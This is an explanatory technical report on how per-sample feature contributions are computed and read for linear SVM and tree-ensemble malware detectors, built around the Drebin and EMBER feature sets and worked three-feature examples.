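# Per-sample feature contributions in linear and tree-based malware detectors

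## How the detectors score a file, and what a contribution vector reports

A malware detector is a program that classifies files as malicious or benign. Detectors based on machine learning do this with a model trained on a large collection of labelled files. The model gives each new file a single number, its *score*, and the detector flags the file when the score passes a threshold. An analyst deciding whether to quarantine a file, or whether an alarm is false, will also want to know which properties of the file produced the score.

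A per-sample explanation splits one file's score into signed amounts called *contributions*, one for each property, or *feature*, that the model takes as input. Papers also call these amounts attributions or relevance. A positive contribution pushes the score towards "malicious", and a negative one pushes it towards "benign". How to split the score is easy to settle for some models and contested for others, because of what the models compute. This report covers linear support vector machines and collections of decision trees.

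### From a file to a feature vector

Both families need a fixed-length list of numbers, called the feature vector. The detectors discussed here get it by static analysis, which parses the file without running it. Dynamic analysis instead runs the file in a closed environment and records its behaviour. Static analysis is fast and lets a detector block a file before it runs, but the features record only what the file contains or declares. Code that an app downloads after installation, or that its author has encrypted, leaves at most indirect traces in the features, so no explanation built on them can recover that code.

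For Android the classic design is Drebin. Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, in *Drebin* (2014), took two parts of an app, the compiled code and the manifest (a file in which the developer declares what the app needs), and collected eight sets of strings from them:

| Set | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware components | manifest | android.hardware.telephony |
| Requested permissions | manifest | SEND_SMS |
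| App components (screens, background services and so on, by name) | manifest | com.rjblackbox.swl.SMSForwarder |
| Filtered intents (system messages the app reacts to) | manifest | BOOT_COMPLETED |
| Restricted API calls (system functions that need a permission) | code | sendTextMessage |
| Used permissions (those that the calls in the code need) | code | SEND_SMS |
| Suspicious API calls | code | getDeviceId |
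| Network addresses | code | code.google.com |

Every distinct string gets its own position in the vector, about 545,000 positions in the original data. An app has a 1 at a position if it contains the string and a 0 if it doesn't, so nearly all of its entries are 0. The vector doesn't record how often or under what circumstances an app does something, so an app that sends a text when the user presses a button and an app that sends one every minute in the background have the same 1 for sendTextMessage. The vector also records some facts several times. An app that sends texts will typically have a 1 for the requested permission, the used permission, the API call and the telephony hardware.

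Windows programs use the Portable Executable format, in which headers describe the file and sections hold its code and data. The usual feature set for these files comes from *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018), and most of its features are measured quantities. One group is a byte histogram, 256 numbers giving the share of each possible byte value. Another combines byte values with entropy, a measure of how random the data looks. A 2,048-byte window moves through the file in steps of 1,024 bytes, and a 16-by-16 grid records which byte values occur at each level of entropy. Compressed or encrypted content has high entropy, so this group picks up packed files. Other groups cover the header fields (target machine, linker version, compile timestamp), the size and entropy of each section, counts of strings such as web addresses, and the imports, which are the functions the program uses from Windows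 libraries.

There is no limit to the possible import names, so EMBER's code hashes each pair of library and function name into one of 1,024 bins. Unrelated functions can land in the same bin. A contribution at one of these positions therefore belongs to the whole bin, and the analyst still has to look up which of the file's imports fell into it.

Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) present the current edition in *EMBER2024*. Its vector has 2,568 numbers, including details of the file's digital signature, 76 string patterns and 88 features for the warnings that a parser raises on malformed files. The dataset covers 3.2 million files from September 2023 to December 2024.

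### From a feature vector to a score

A linear support vector machine (SVM) multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds everything up:

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$$

Here $x$ is the feature vector, $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. *Explaining Black-box Android Malware Detection* (Melis, Maiorca and colleagues, 2018) uses a version for Drebin in which an app counts as malware if $f(x) \ge 0$. Because Drebin's features are 0 or 1, the score is the sum of the weights of the strings that the app contains, plus $b$.

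Training picks the weights that separate the two classes with the widest possible gap, or margin. Write $y_i = +1$ for a malicious training file and $y_i = -1$ for a benign one. The algorithm then minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C \sum_i \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - y_i f(x_i)\bigr)$$

The first term keeps the weights small, which widens the margin. The second penalizes each training file that lies inside the margin or on the wrong side of it, and the constant $C$ scales this penalty. The algorithm fits all weights together, so the weight of one string depends on which other strings are in the vector and doesn't measure how suspicious that string is by itself.

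Each inner node of a decision tree compares one feature with a cut-off, and the result determines which branch the file takes next. After a few comparisons the file reaches a leaf, and the number stored there is the tree's output. In the simplest case, that number is the share of training files in the leaf that were malicious. Unlike a linear model, a tree can make one feature matter only when another has certain values, because each node tests only the files that reach it.

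A single tree is usually a weak detector, so practitioners combine many. In a random forest, each of $M$ trees learns from its own random resample of the training data, and the score is the average of their outputs:

$$F(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} T_m(x)$$

Gradient-boosted trees come one after another instead. The algorithm looks at the errors that the sum of the trees so far still makes on the training files, fits the next tree to those errors, and adds a scaled-down copy of it:

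$$F(x) = F_0 + \eta \sum_{m=1}^{M} T_m(x)$$

The starting value $F_0$ is a constant and $\eta$ is the learning rate, often around 0.1. The leaves of boosted trees hold positive or negative amounts, and their sum is a log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the file is malicious. LightGBM and XGBoost are the common implementations. *Trouble With Time* (Raff and Kapoor, 2026), which trains XGBoost on EMBER2024 features for the related task of checking timestamps, gives the conversion to a probability as $p = 1/(1 + e^{-F})$. The LightGBM detector of Joyce and colleagues has 500 boosting rounds with 64 leaves per tree, so a file's score is the sum of 500 leaf values out of about 32,000.

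Contributions add up in log-odds but not in probabilities, so the same contribution can change the probability by different amounts. An extra +1 moves a file from a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but it moves a file already at 0.95 only to 0.98.

How well do such detectors work? Rates published before 2025 are history, including Drebin's original 94% detection at 1% false alarms, since both malware and ordinary software have changed too much. On EMBER2024, Joyce and colleagues report that boosted trees detect 94.48% of malicious files at a false-positive rate of 1%, on files from the twelve weeks after the training period. Basciano, Farina and Monteleone (2026), in *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*, still cite that figure for detectors of this kind. The same model does much worse on a "challenge" set of about 6,300 malicious files that no antivirus product had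 flagged at first. Mixed in with the benign test files, these give an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.57, where 1 is perfect. (Part of that drop comes from the mixture, in which malicious files are rare.)

Ageing is the larger problem. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) ranked 30 Windows detectors on accuracy, ageing, resistance to attack and speed. Boosted trees on EMBER features came first, yet their F1 score, which combines missed malware and false alarms into one number up to 1, fell from 0.99 on files from the training period to 0.78 on files from later years. *From Signals to Behaviors* (Song, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) retrained Drebin, the linear Android detector, on apps from 2021 to 2023, and it missed 27.3% of malware from 2024 to 2026. These detectors are good but still make many mistakes, which their feature contributions also have to explain.

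### An app with three features

A small example makes it possible to do every calculation by hand. It has three features, each 0 or 1:

- $S$: the app requests permission to send SMS messages.
- $B$: the app starts when the phone boots.
- $L$: the app has a launcher icon.

All three features exist in Drebin. In Melis and colleagues' data, the SMS permission occurs in 3.19% of benign apps and 53.89% of malware, starting at boot in 6.73% and 66.08%, and the launcher entry in 96.42% and 93.56%. The first two separate the classes well and the third hardly at all. The app to explain has all three features, and the numbers from here on are invented.

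The linear detector is

$$f = 1.2\,S + 0.5\,B - 0.8\,L - 0.3$$

and it flags an app if $f$ is at least 0. The app scores $1.2 + 0.5 - 0.8 - 0.3 = 0.6$, so the verdict is "malicious".

The tree detector tests $S$ first. If $S = 0$, it outputs 0.1. If $S = 1$, it then tests $B$ and outputs 0.5 for $B = 0$ or 0.9 for $B = 1$. It never tests $L$. An app counts as malicious if its output is above 0.6, and this app's output is 0.9.

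Several methods also need a set of other apps for comparison. Let there be 100 of them:

| $S$ | $B$ | Apps | Tree output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 8 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 72 | 0.1 |

Of the 100 apps, 95 have a launcher icon. The tree's mean output over all 100 apps is $(10 \times 0.9 + 10 \times 0.5 + 80 \times 0.1)/100 = 0.22$. The two suspicious features tend to occur together. Half of the apps with $S = 1$ start at boot, compared with one in ten of the others.

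### The explanation vector

A file's *explanation vector* lists the contributions of all features for that file. If $\phi_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$, the vector in the example is $(\phi_S, \phi_B, \phi_L)$. The vector has about 545,000 entries for a Drebin app and 2,568 for a Windows file in the current EMBER format. In practice, an analyst looks at the ten or twenty largest entries.

Most methods aim for *additivity*: the contributions should sum to the difference between the file's score and the score of some reference,

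$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f_{\text{base}}$$

Papers also call this completeness or local accuracy. The reference is the *baseline*. It can be a single input, such as a vector of zeros, or a set of files whose scores are averaged, called the *background*. For the tree detector and the 100 apps above, the contributions must sum to $0.9 - 0.22 = 0.68$.

The sum of the contributions depends on the baseline. In the linear detector, an app with none of the three features scores −0.3, and measured from that score the contributions must sum to 0.9. The 100 background apps have a lower mean score, −0.73, because nearly all of them have the launcher icon, which has a negative weight. Measured from that mean, the contributions must sum to 1.33. Both baselines are valid. The first compares the app with an empty one, which is simple but hardly realistic, and the second compares it with a typical app in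 a particular collection. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, count the background among the choices an analyst must make before the contributions have definite values. (SHAP is a widely used method based on Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all orders of revealing the features.) A contribution quoted without its baseline is therefore incomplete.

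Additivity fixes the sum of the contributions but not how that sum is divided among the features. For the tree detector, the vectors $(0.68, 0, 0)$, $(0.34, 0.34, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 0.68)$ all satisfy it, even though the last assigns the whole sum to the launcher icon, a feature that the tree never tests. Any method needs a further rule to choose among these vectors, and methods differ mainly in which rule they use.

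The explanations so far are *local*, meaning that each concerns one file. A *global* explanation describes the model's behaviour over many files. One way to get it is to average the local ones, as Melis and colleagues did separately for benign apps, for malware and for the 15 largest malware families in their data. The two can differ a great deal, so a ranking of globally important features is a poor guide to why the detector flagged a particular file. In one of their examples, a malicious app of the SmsWatcher family, the component name SMSForwarder accounted for 9.72% of the total relevance in the linear SVM, close to the 10.94% of the SMS permission itself. That name occurs in only 0.04% of malware, so an average over all malicious apps would give it almost no weight. Averaging also lets positive and negative contributions cancel.

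### Score, verdict and malice

An explanation vector divides a file's score among its features. It doesn't fully explain the verdict, which also depends on the threshold that the operator sets, usually to keep false alarms rare. Raising the tree detector's threshold from 0.6 to 0.95 changes the example app's verdict to benign but leaves its score and all its contributions unchanged.

A feature can also affect the score without changing the verdict. In the linear detector, $B$ adds 0.5 to the app's score, but without $B$ the app would still score 0.1 and count as malicious. Without $S$ it would score −0.6 and count as benign. If the app had no launcher icon, its score would be 1.4, and even removing $S$, the feature with the largest weight, would leave it malicious at 0.2. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) makes the general point that a feature with a large importance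 weight may have no effect on the decision. It proposes using a counterfactual explanation, a set of changes to the input that would have altered the outcome. This is more useful than contributions to an analyst who wants to know what it would take to clear a file. For the example app under the tree detector, dropping either $S$ or $B$ is enough.

A gap remains between the detector's verdict and what makes a file malicious, if it is malicious. Song and colleagues argue that malice depends on behaviour in context. Sending a text message is harmless when the user triggers it, but it is an attack when an app silently sends messages to premium numbers. The feature vector doesn't record what the user knows. A legitimate messaging app that starts at boot and has an icon gets $S = B = L = 1$, just like the example app. It therefore gets the same score, and the same contributions from any method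 that uses only the model, the feature vector and the baseline. Such confusion is common in practice. When Song and colleagues ran their retrained Drebin on 270 benign apps that each declared at least nine dangerous permissions, it flagged 65.2% of them. Even a perfectly accurate explanation of those scores would not make the verdicts correct.

The explanation can still be useful. Arp and colleagues noticed in 2014 that most of Drebin's false alarms were apps with SMS functions and access to sensitive data. They suggested that the explanation could help in these cases, because a user who reads that an app sends texts can judge whether that fits the app's purpose. The user still has to judge the context, using the contributions only to find the relevant features.

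Some features, such as the compile timestamp in a Windows header, give the analyst no such starting point. Raff and Kapoor compared the timestamp with the date on which each file first reached VirusTotal, a service that scans files with some 70 antivirus products. They found large disagreements about as often in benign programs as in malicious ones, so a strange timestamp is weak evidence of malice. But in a collection that Basciano and colleagues assembled, the year in the timestamp alone ranked a malicious file above a benign one 83% of the time, because the malicious and benign files came from different sources and periods. They removed the field before training. Otherwise, a detector could have relied on it heavily, and a large contribution from the timestamp would have described that detector correctly but mostly reflected how the dataset was assembled.

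## Linear detectors: weight times feature

The linear score $f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$ has one term per feature, so $w_i x_i$ can be taken as the contribution of feature $i$. The contributions add up to $f(x) - b$, and $b$ is the score of an input with zeros everywhere, so additivity holds with the vector of zeros as the baseline. Setting feature $i$ to 0 lowers the score by $w_i x_i$, whatever values the other features have. Trees lack this property. In the example tree, starting at boot adds 0.4 to an app's output only if the app also requests the SMS permission, so adding a fixed amount per feature can't reproduce the tree's outputs.

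Under the linear detector, the example app gets +1.2 for $S$, +0.5 for $B$ and −0.8 for $L$.

### Drebin's procedure

Arp and colleagues built this calculation into Drebin from the start. *Explainable AI for Android Malware Detection* (Liu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, 2022) describes the explanation as a feature's weight in the classifier multiplied by the feature's actual value. Drebin remains a common baseline, so *Don't Trust Us* (2026) uses its SVM in a new detection pipeline.

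When every feature is 0 or 1, the program only needs to add up the weights of the strings that the app contains. Arp and colleagues write the score without a constant and compare it with a threshold $t$, which is equivalent to setting $b = -t$ and comparing with 0.

While adding up the weights, the program keeps the $k$ largest positive ones in a heap, a data structure that gives quick access to the smallest number stored in it. The program compares each new weight only with that smallest one and replaces it if the new weight is larger. The same pass over the app's strings therefore produces both the score and the explanation, with almost no extra computation. This mattered because the detector was meant to run on a phone. The model took up about 280 kilobytes, and analysing an app, including feature extraction, took 10 seconds on average on five popular smartphones.

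The last step turns the $k$ strings into sentences. Each of the eight feature sets has a template, such as "Communication with host %s" for network addresses, and the program fills in the string. Permissions get descriptions adapted from the Android documentation, and strings frequent in malware, such as SEND_SMS, get their own descriptions. Arp and colleagues show the result for a trojan of the GoldDream family. The app requests 16 permissions, a list many users would ignore, while the screen with Drebin's sentences shows that the app contacts an external server and sends text messages, and also displays the score.

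With $k = 2$, a user of the example detector would read that the app requests permission to send SMS messages and that booting the phone triggers an action. The launcher icon would not appear for any $k$, because its weight is negative. The sentences also omit the weights, and some of their wording does not depend on the model. The template for app components contains the word "suspicious", so any component that is selected is called suspicious, even if its weight is barely above zero.

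### Four malware families and two kinds of error

To check the explanations, Arp and colleagues took four well-known malware families, found the features that contributed most in each sample, and averaged the results over each family. These are the top five:

| FakeInstaller | DroidKungFu | GoldDream | GingerMaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| sendSMS 1.12 | SIG_STR 2.02 | sendSMS 1.07 | USER_PRESENT 0.67 |
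| SEND_SMS 0.84 | system/bin/su 1.30 | lebar.gicp.net 0.93 | getSubscriberId 0.64 |
| android.hardware.telephony 0.57 | BATTERY_CHANGED_ACTION 1.26 | DELETE_PACKAGES 0.58 | READ_PHONE_STATE 0.55 |
| sendTextMessage 0.52 | READ_PHONE_STATE 0.54 | SMS_RECEIVED 0.56 | system/bin/su 0.44 |
| READ_PHONE_STATE 0.50 | getSubscriberId 0.49 | getSubscriberId 0.53 | HttpPost 0.38 |

The lists fit what analysts knew about the families. FakeInstaller hides in repackaged copies of popular apps and sends messages to premium numbers, and four of its five features concern SMS. DroidKungFu tries to gain root access (full control of the device), and system/bin/su is the command for that. Its features SIG_STR and BATTERY_CHANGED_ACTION are system messages that start its malicious service in the background. The second feature for GoldDream is the server where it sends stolen data.

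Nobody gave the SVM these descriptions, so the match is good evidence that it learned real traits of the families. The match is a weaker test of the explanation method, because a linear model's contributions are correct by arithmetic and would be just as correct if the SVM had learned irrelevant patterns.

The numbers are family averages, so they differ slightly from weights. A linear model has one weight for each string, so if one trained model produced the whole table, a string's average can differ between families only because more or fewer members contain it. The su command averages 1.30 in DroidKungFu and 0.44 in GingerMaster. Its weight would then be at least 1.30, and at most about a third of the GingerMaster samples could contain it.

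Arp and colleagues also recorded which feature sets reach the top five in each of the 20 largest families. Requested permissions are in the top five for all 20 families, suspicious API calls for 15 and network addresses for 10. Used permissions are there for only one, perhaps because they mostly duplicate information in other sets.

Arp and colleagues report that Drebin's false alarms came from apps that used SMS functions and accessed sensitive data, and that these apps often showed very little benign behaviour. In a linear score, this means that few negative terms offset the positive ones, as in the example app without its launcher icon. A list of the largest positive weights would show the SMS and data-access features but not the lack of benign ones.

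Drebin makes the opposite mistake with Gappusin, a family with 58 samples in the data. Gappusin is the only one of the 20 largest families that Drebin could not detect reliably; it detected more than 90% of the samples in each of the others. Many Gappusin samples contain features that match the family's description, including the name of its server. But these features are too few to lift the score over the threshold, because Gappusin mainly downloads other malicious apps and does little harm itself. An analyst who read the top features of a missed sample would find suspicious entries but nothing to explain the "benign" verdict.

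### Measuring from the background mean

To measure contributions from the background instead of from an empty app, subtract each feature's mean over the background:

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \mu_i)$$

The means over the 100 background apps are 0.20 for $S$, 0.18 for $B$ and 0.95 for $L$. The table gives both versions for the example app. It also shows each contribution as a percentage of the sum of absolute values, the normalisation that Melis and colleagues use.

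| | Weight times feature | Share | From the background mean | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $S$ | +1.20 | 48% | +0.96 | 68% |
| $B$ | +0.50 | 20% | +0.41 | 29% |
| $L$ | −0.80 | −32% | −0.04 | −3% |
| Starting value | −0.30 | | −0.73 | |
| Score | 0.60 | | 0.60 | |

The launcher icon's share of the explanation falls from a third to almost nothing because 95 of the background apps also have an icon. Replacing the app's value of $L$ with theirs leaves the score unchanged. Replacing it with the value from any of the other 5 removes the icon and raises the score by 0.8. The average rise across all the background apps is 0.04, so having the icon contributes −0.04.

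Take an app with $S = B = 1$ and no icon. Weight times feature gives $L$ a contribution of 0, as it does for every absent feature. The centred form gives $-0.8 \times (0 - 0.95) = +0.76$, nearly twice the contribution of starting at boot. Lacking an icon is unusual in this background, and it makes the score 0.8 higher than it would be with one. In both versions, the contributions with and without the icon differ by 0.8, since the baseline only moves the zero point. The difference between two apps' contributions for the same feature is therefore the same under any baseline, provided that both apps use the same one.

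The centred form is also the Shapley value of a linear model, if unrevealed features take their values from the background. Suppose that a set $T$ of features has been revealed. The average score is then

$$v(T) = b + \sum_{i \in T} w_i x_i + \sum_{i \notin T} w_i \mu_i$$

Revealing feature $i$ replaces $w_i\mu_i$ with $w_i x_i$ and leaves the other terms unchanged. The score therefore changes by $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$ regardless of which features came earlier, and averaging over all orders gives the same value. In the example, the order $S$, $B$, $L$ takes the score from −0.73 to 0.23, 0.64 and 0.60, while the order $L$, $B$, $S$ takes it to −0.77, −0.36 and 0.60. In both orders, $S$ adds 0.96, $B$ adds 0.41 and $L$ subtracts 0.04. The contributions can be computed without sampling orders, in time proportional to the number of features.

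Lundberg and Lee (2017) call this result Linear SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Their derivation assumes that the features are independent, as does the proof in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019). This assumption is necessary only when the value function uses the revealed features to predict the missing ones. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) makes this distinction and states that the formula also holds for dependent features when missing values are filled in from the background data regardless of the revealed ones.

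*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) describes the centred contribution as the change in a linear model's output when the feature is set to its average. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, used this in a test on loan applications. They trained a logistic regression to predict defaults, ranked each applicant's features by contribution, and set up to ten of them to the mean, one after another. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster when features were ranked by centred contribution than when they were ranked by values that use correlations between features. The arithmetic of a linear model nearly guarantees this outcome, so the experiment mainly shows how large the difference can be on real data.

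### The launcher icon in real data

A feature that almost every app has can make a large contribution in a real detector as well as in an invented example. Melis and colleagues explained one benign app that the linear SVM misclassified. The launcher entry, which nearly all apps in both classes have, received −15.40% of the relevance, second in magnitude only to the SMS permission with 26.89%.

Centring would nearly remove the launcher entry's contribution. With all of Melis and colleagues' apps as the background, the entry's mean is about 0.963, so an app that has it would keep only 3.7% of the uncentred contribution. The SMS permission's mean is about 0.054, so an app that has it would keep about 95% of the permission's uncentred contribution. The launcher entry's contribution would fall from 57% of the SMS permission's to about 2%.

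Such a feature can have a large weight because a string that nearly every app contains behaves almost like part of the constant. Changing the example detector's weight for $L$ from −0.8 to 0 and its constant from −0.3 to −1.1 leaves the scores of the 95 background apps with an icon unchanged. Although the two detectors agree on almost every app, the icon's contribution under weight times feature changes from −0.8 to 0. The centred contribution changes only from −0.04 to 0.

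Choosing whether to record a property or its absence has a similar effect. If a feature $N$, which is 1 when an app has *no* icon, replaces $L$, the detector becomes $1.2S + 0.5B + 0.8N - 1.1$ and gives every app the same score as before. The example app has $N = 0$, so weight times feature now gives the icon a contribution of 0, while the centred form still gives $0.8 \times (0 - 0.05) = -0.04$. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example, using a model that takes height, weight and gender. Being male contributes 0 if men are coded as 0, and −10 if they are coded as 1. With a mean baseline, the contribution is the same under either coding.

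### Which question each baseline answers

With a zero baseline, the contributions show how much the strings in an app add to its score, compared with an app that has none of them. Every entry in the list then refers to something an analyst can find in the file, which suits Drebin's sentences. With a mean baseline, the contributions show why the app scores differently from the average app in the collection. This is usually closer to what an analyst wants to know, though it depends on the collection.

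Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, treat contributions in general as contrastive explanations, which compare an input with a chosen distribution of reference inputs, so an analyst can pick the comparison to fit the task. Suppose the analyst already knows that an app sends texts and wants to know how it differs from others that do. The background is then the 20 apps that request the SMS permission. All of them have $S = 1$, so $S$ contributes nothing, even though its weight is still 1.2. Half of them start at boot, so $B$ contributes $0.5 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.25$.

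The baselines also treat absent features differently. A Drebin app lacks nearly all of the roughly 545,000 possible strings, and the centred form gives each absent string a contribution of $-w_i\mu_i$. Most of these contributions are tiny because hardly any app contains the string, but the explanation can now include features that are not in the file. Melis and colleagues chose their method partly to avoid this, because they observed that on sparse Android data, explanations based on the gradient alone tend to highlight many features the app doesn't have, which makes them hard to interpret.

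However, the absence of a feature is sometimes the main evidence. *A Deep Dive Inside DREBIN* (Daoudi, Allix and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in its 2019 apps, 97.7% of benign apps but only 17.3% of malware contained a call to getSystemService, a routine Android function. A linear detector that used this call alone would need a negative weight for it and a positive constant, so that apps without the call score above 0. Weight times feature would then give the call a contribution of 0 in every detected app. The whole score would come from the constant, and only the centred form would attribute any of it to the missing call.

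### Numerical features

All of Drebin's features run from 0 to 1, so the sizes of their weights can be compared, but the features of Windows files have different units. If a developer records a file's size in kilobytes instead of bytes, the same detector needs a weight 1,000 times as large, which changes a ranking by weight even though the detector's output is the same. The product $w_i x_i$ doesn't change, because the value shrinks by the same factor.

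Shifting a feature's zero point changes the product of weight and feature. For example, if a detector has a weight of 0.1 per year for the compile date, a file from 2020 gets a contribution of 5.0 when years are counted from 1970 and 2.0 when they are counted from 2000. The constant term changes to compensate, so the total score stays the same. If the background mean is 2018, the centred contribution is 0.2 in both cases. Year zero is only a calendar convention here, so an analyst learns nothing about the file by comparing its date with zero.

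Before they train an SVM, practitioners usually rescale numerical features. The term $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$ in the training objective penalizes large weights, so a feature with a very small numerical range would otherwise have little chance to influence the score. A common choice is to subtract the training mean and divide by the standard deviation $\sigma_i$. With a learned weight $w'_i$ for the rescaled feature, weight times feature becomes

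$$w'_i\,\frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

which is already the centred contribution, with the training set as the background. Scaling each feature to the range from 0 to 1 instead puts the zero at the smallest value in the training data. Two analysts can thus both report "weight times feature" and use different baselines without noticing, so it helps to state how the features were scaled.

### The constant

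The constant $b$ is not part of any feature's contribution. In the example it is −0.3, so the contributions must total at least +0.3 before the detector flags an app, or +0.73 if they are measured from the background mean. Any rule for dividing the constant among the features would be arbitrary, so it is clearer to show it on a separate line as the starting value.

Centred contributions must be added to the mean score, which is −0.73 in this example, to give the app's score of 0.6. Lundberg and Lee's formula for Linear SHAP instead uses $b$ as the starting value, which would give $-0.3 + 1.33 = 1.03$. Their general diagram of the method does start from the mean output.

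### What a top-k list leaves out

Daoudi and colleagues raise two objections to Drebin's explanations. The first is that a raw weight doesn't show how much a feature matters to the decision. In their example, the top feature of a DroidKungFu sample, SIG_STR, has a weight of 0.966. That could be most of the evidence or a small part of it, depending on the weights of the app's other features. Even the five largest weights together may add up to less than the rest.

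Their second objection concerns the choice of $k$. Drebin used five features in its experiments and gave no rule for choosing $k$. Daoudi and colleagues counted the features with positive weights in test samples from the ten largest families and found from 4 to more than 100 per app, with wide variation even within a family. Five features can therefore include all the positive evidence for some apps but only a small part of it for others.

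Normalising each contribution to a percentage of the total absolute amount answers much of the first objection, because the reader can then see how much a list covers. Melis and colleagues print the ten largest contributions for three apps under the linear SVM. In absolute value, these cover 88% of the total for the misclassified benign app, 70% for a malicious app of the SmsWatcher family, and only 21% for one of the Plankton family, whose largest contribution is 3.00%. The Plankton list looks as complete as the other two but leaves out almost four fifths of the explanation. An analyst could extend each list until it reaches, say, 80%, which would also answer part of the second objection.

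Percentage shares are not comparable across apps in the way that raw contributions are, because each share depends on the app's total absolute contribution. The launcher entry has the same weight in every app under a given linear model, but its share is −15.40% in the benign app, −6.26% in the SmsWatcher app and −2.50% in the Plankton app. Only the total differs, and the Plankton app's is about six times the benign app's.

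A feature's share of the total also doesn't show how much the verdict depends on that feature. Removing $S$ changes the verdict to benign for the example app, but not for the same app without an icon. Yet $S$ has a share of 48% in the first case and 71% (1.2 out of 1.7) in the second. The shares don't reflect the verdict's dependence on $S$ because dividing by the total discards both the constant and the distance to the threshold. Normalising does show how the evidence is distributed, as Daoudi and colleagues wanted.

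For a linear detector with 0/1 features, $k$ can be set to the smallest number of present features whose removal would change the verdict. It can be found by removing features with positive contributions, largest first, until the score falls below the threshold. Removing $S$ alone is enough for the example app, but the app without an icon requires removing both $S$ and $B$. This number counts entries in the feature vector, and one edit to a real app can change several of them. For example, Drebin records a "used" permission only if the app also requests it, so deleting the request for SEND_SMS removes two features.

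## Gradients, and surrogate models for forests

The weight of a feature in a linear detector is also a slope: if $x_i$ rises by a small amount, the score changes by $w_i$ times that amount. Other models have no single weight per feature, but many of them do have slopes, which can differ from one input to the next. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2010), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, turned this into a general method. If a classifier outputs the probability $p(x)$ that an input belongs to the positive class, they explain an input $x_0$ by the gradient of $p$ at that point, which lists the slopes for all features:

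$$\eta_p(x_0) = \nabla p(x)\,\big|_{x = x_0}$$

A positive entry means a slight increase in the feature would raise the probability, and the size of the entry shows how steeply. Baehrens and colleagues call this list the explanation vector, but its entries are slopes and don't by themselves divide a score among the features.

In their main test, which came from drug discovery, they trained a classifier on 2,000 of 6,512 chemical compounds to predict which ones cause mutations, describing each compound by its counts of 142 molecular substructures. When they ranked the substructures by average slope, nine of the ten known to cause mutations were near the top, and the five known to counteract this effect had an average rank of 138. Epoxides make most compounds mutagenic but not steroids, and the slope for epoxides was accordingly positive for most compounds and just below zero for steroids.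 Slopes suit this task well because chemists want to know how to alter a compound, and a slope shows how the prediction would change if they did.

Slopes of a probability have a drawback for confident verdicts. If the probability comes from a log-odds score $F$, then

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at 0.99, so the clearest cases get the smallest slopes. The factor is the same for every feature, so it does not change their ranking, and differentiating the score instead of the probability avoids the problem. A worse case is an input where the probability peaks, because all slopes there are exactly zero. Baehrens and colleagues suggest using second derivatives at such inputs, which can show that a feature matters but not in which direction. They concede that even this fails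 where the probability is flat.

### Classifiers that give only a label

Some classifiers output no probability. For these, Baehrens and colleagues build an imitation of the classifier $g$ and differentiate the imitation. They let $g$ label a set of points $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and estimate the probability of class $c$ at $x$ as the share of nearby points with that label:

$$\hat p(c \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i:\, g(x_i) = c} k_\sigma(x - x_i)}{\sum_i k_\sigma(x - x_i)}$$

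The function $k_\sigma$ is a bell curve that gives close points more weight than distant ones, and its width $\sigma$ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. Statisticians call an estimate weighted this way a Parzen window estimate. Baehrens and colleagues choose the $\sigma$ at which the imitation's predictions differ from those of $g$ least often. For an SVM that distinguished handwritten twos from eights, the predictions differed on 2% of the test images.

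The imitation depends on $g$ only through its labels. Baehrens and colleagues point out that two classifiers that agree on every label therefore get the same explanation, even if they compute the labels differently.

### Sensitivity and contribution

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference between slopes and contributions with an investment example. A model predicts someone's capital in ten years as $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the sums put into two investments. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the person put $1,000 into the first and $10 into the second, the first contributes $1,050 of the final capital and the second $100. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) calls the slopes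 sensitivity and the contributions saliency.

In the linear detector from the earlier examples, the gradient is $(1.2,\ 0.5,\ -0.8)$ for every app, including one with none of the three features. Likewise, ranking features by gradient in Drebin's linear SVM produces the same list for every app, and any one app usually lacks most of the features on it. A nonlinear model gives each app its own gradient, but many of the features it highlights are still absent from the app, a problem Melis and colleagues observed on Android data. The gradient entries for absent features estimate how the score would change if someone added those features. This helps an attacker who wants to disguise an app, but it doesn't show an analyst what in the app led to its score.

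Slopes are also harder to interpret for features that can only be 0 or 1. A slope describes the effect of a tiny change, but an app either requests a permission or doesn't. Changing a feature from 0 to 1 changes a linear model's score by exactly the slope, but it may change a nonlinear model's score by a different amount.

### Gradient times input

Melis and colleagues removed the absent features in 2018 by multiplying each slope by the feature's value. Their procedure has three steps:

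1. Compute $v = \nabla f(x) \cdot x$, multiplying entry by entry.
2. Divide by the sum of absolute values: $r = v / \lVert v \rVert_1$.
3. Rank the features by the absolute value of $r$.

For a linear detector, each entry of $v$ is a feature's weight times its value. For a nonlinear detector, the gradient of the output at the app replaces the weights. An absent feature has $x_i = 0$, so its contribution is always 0.

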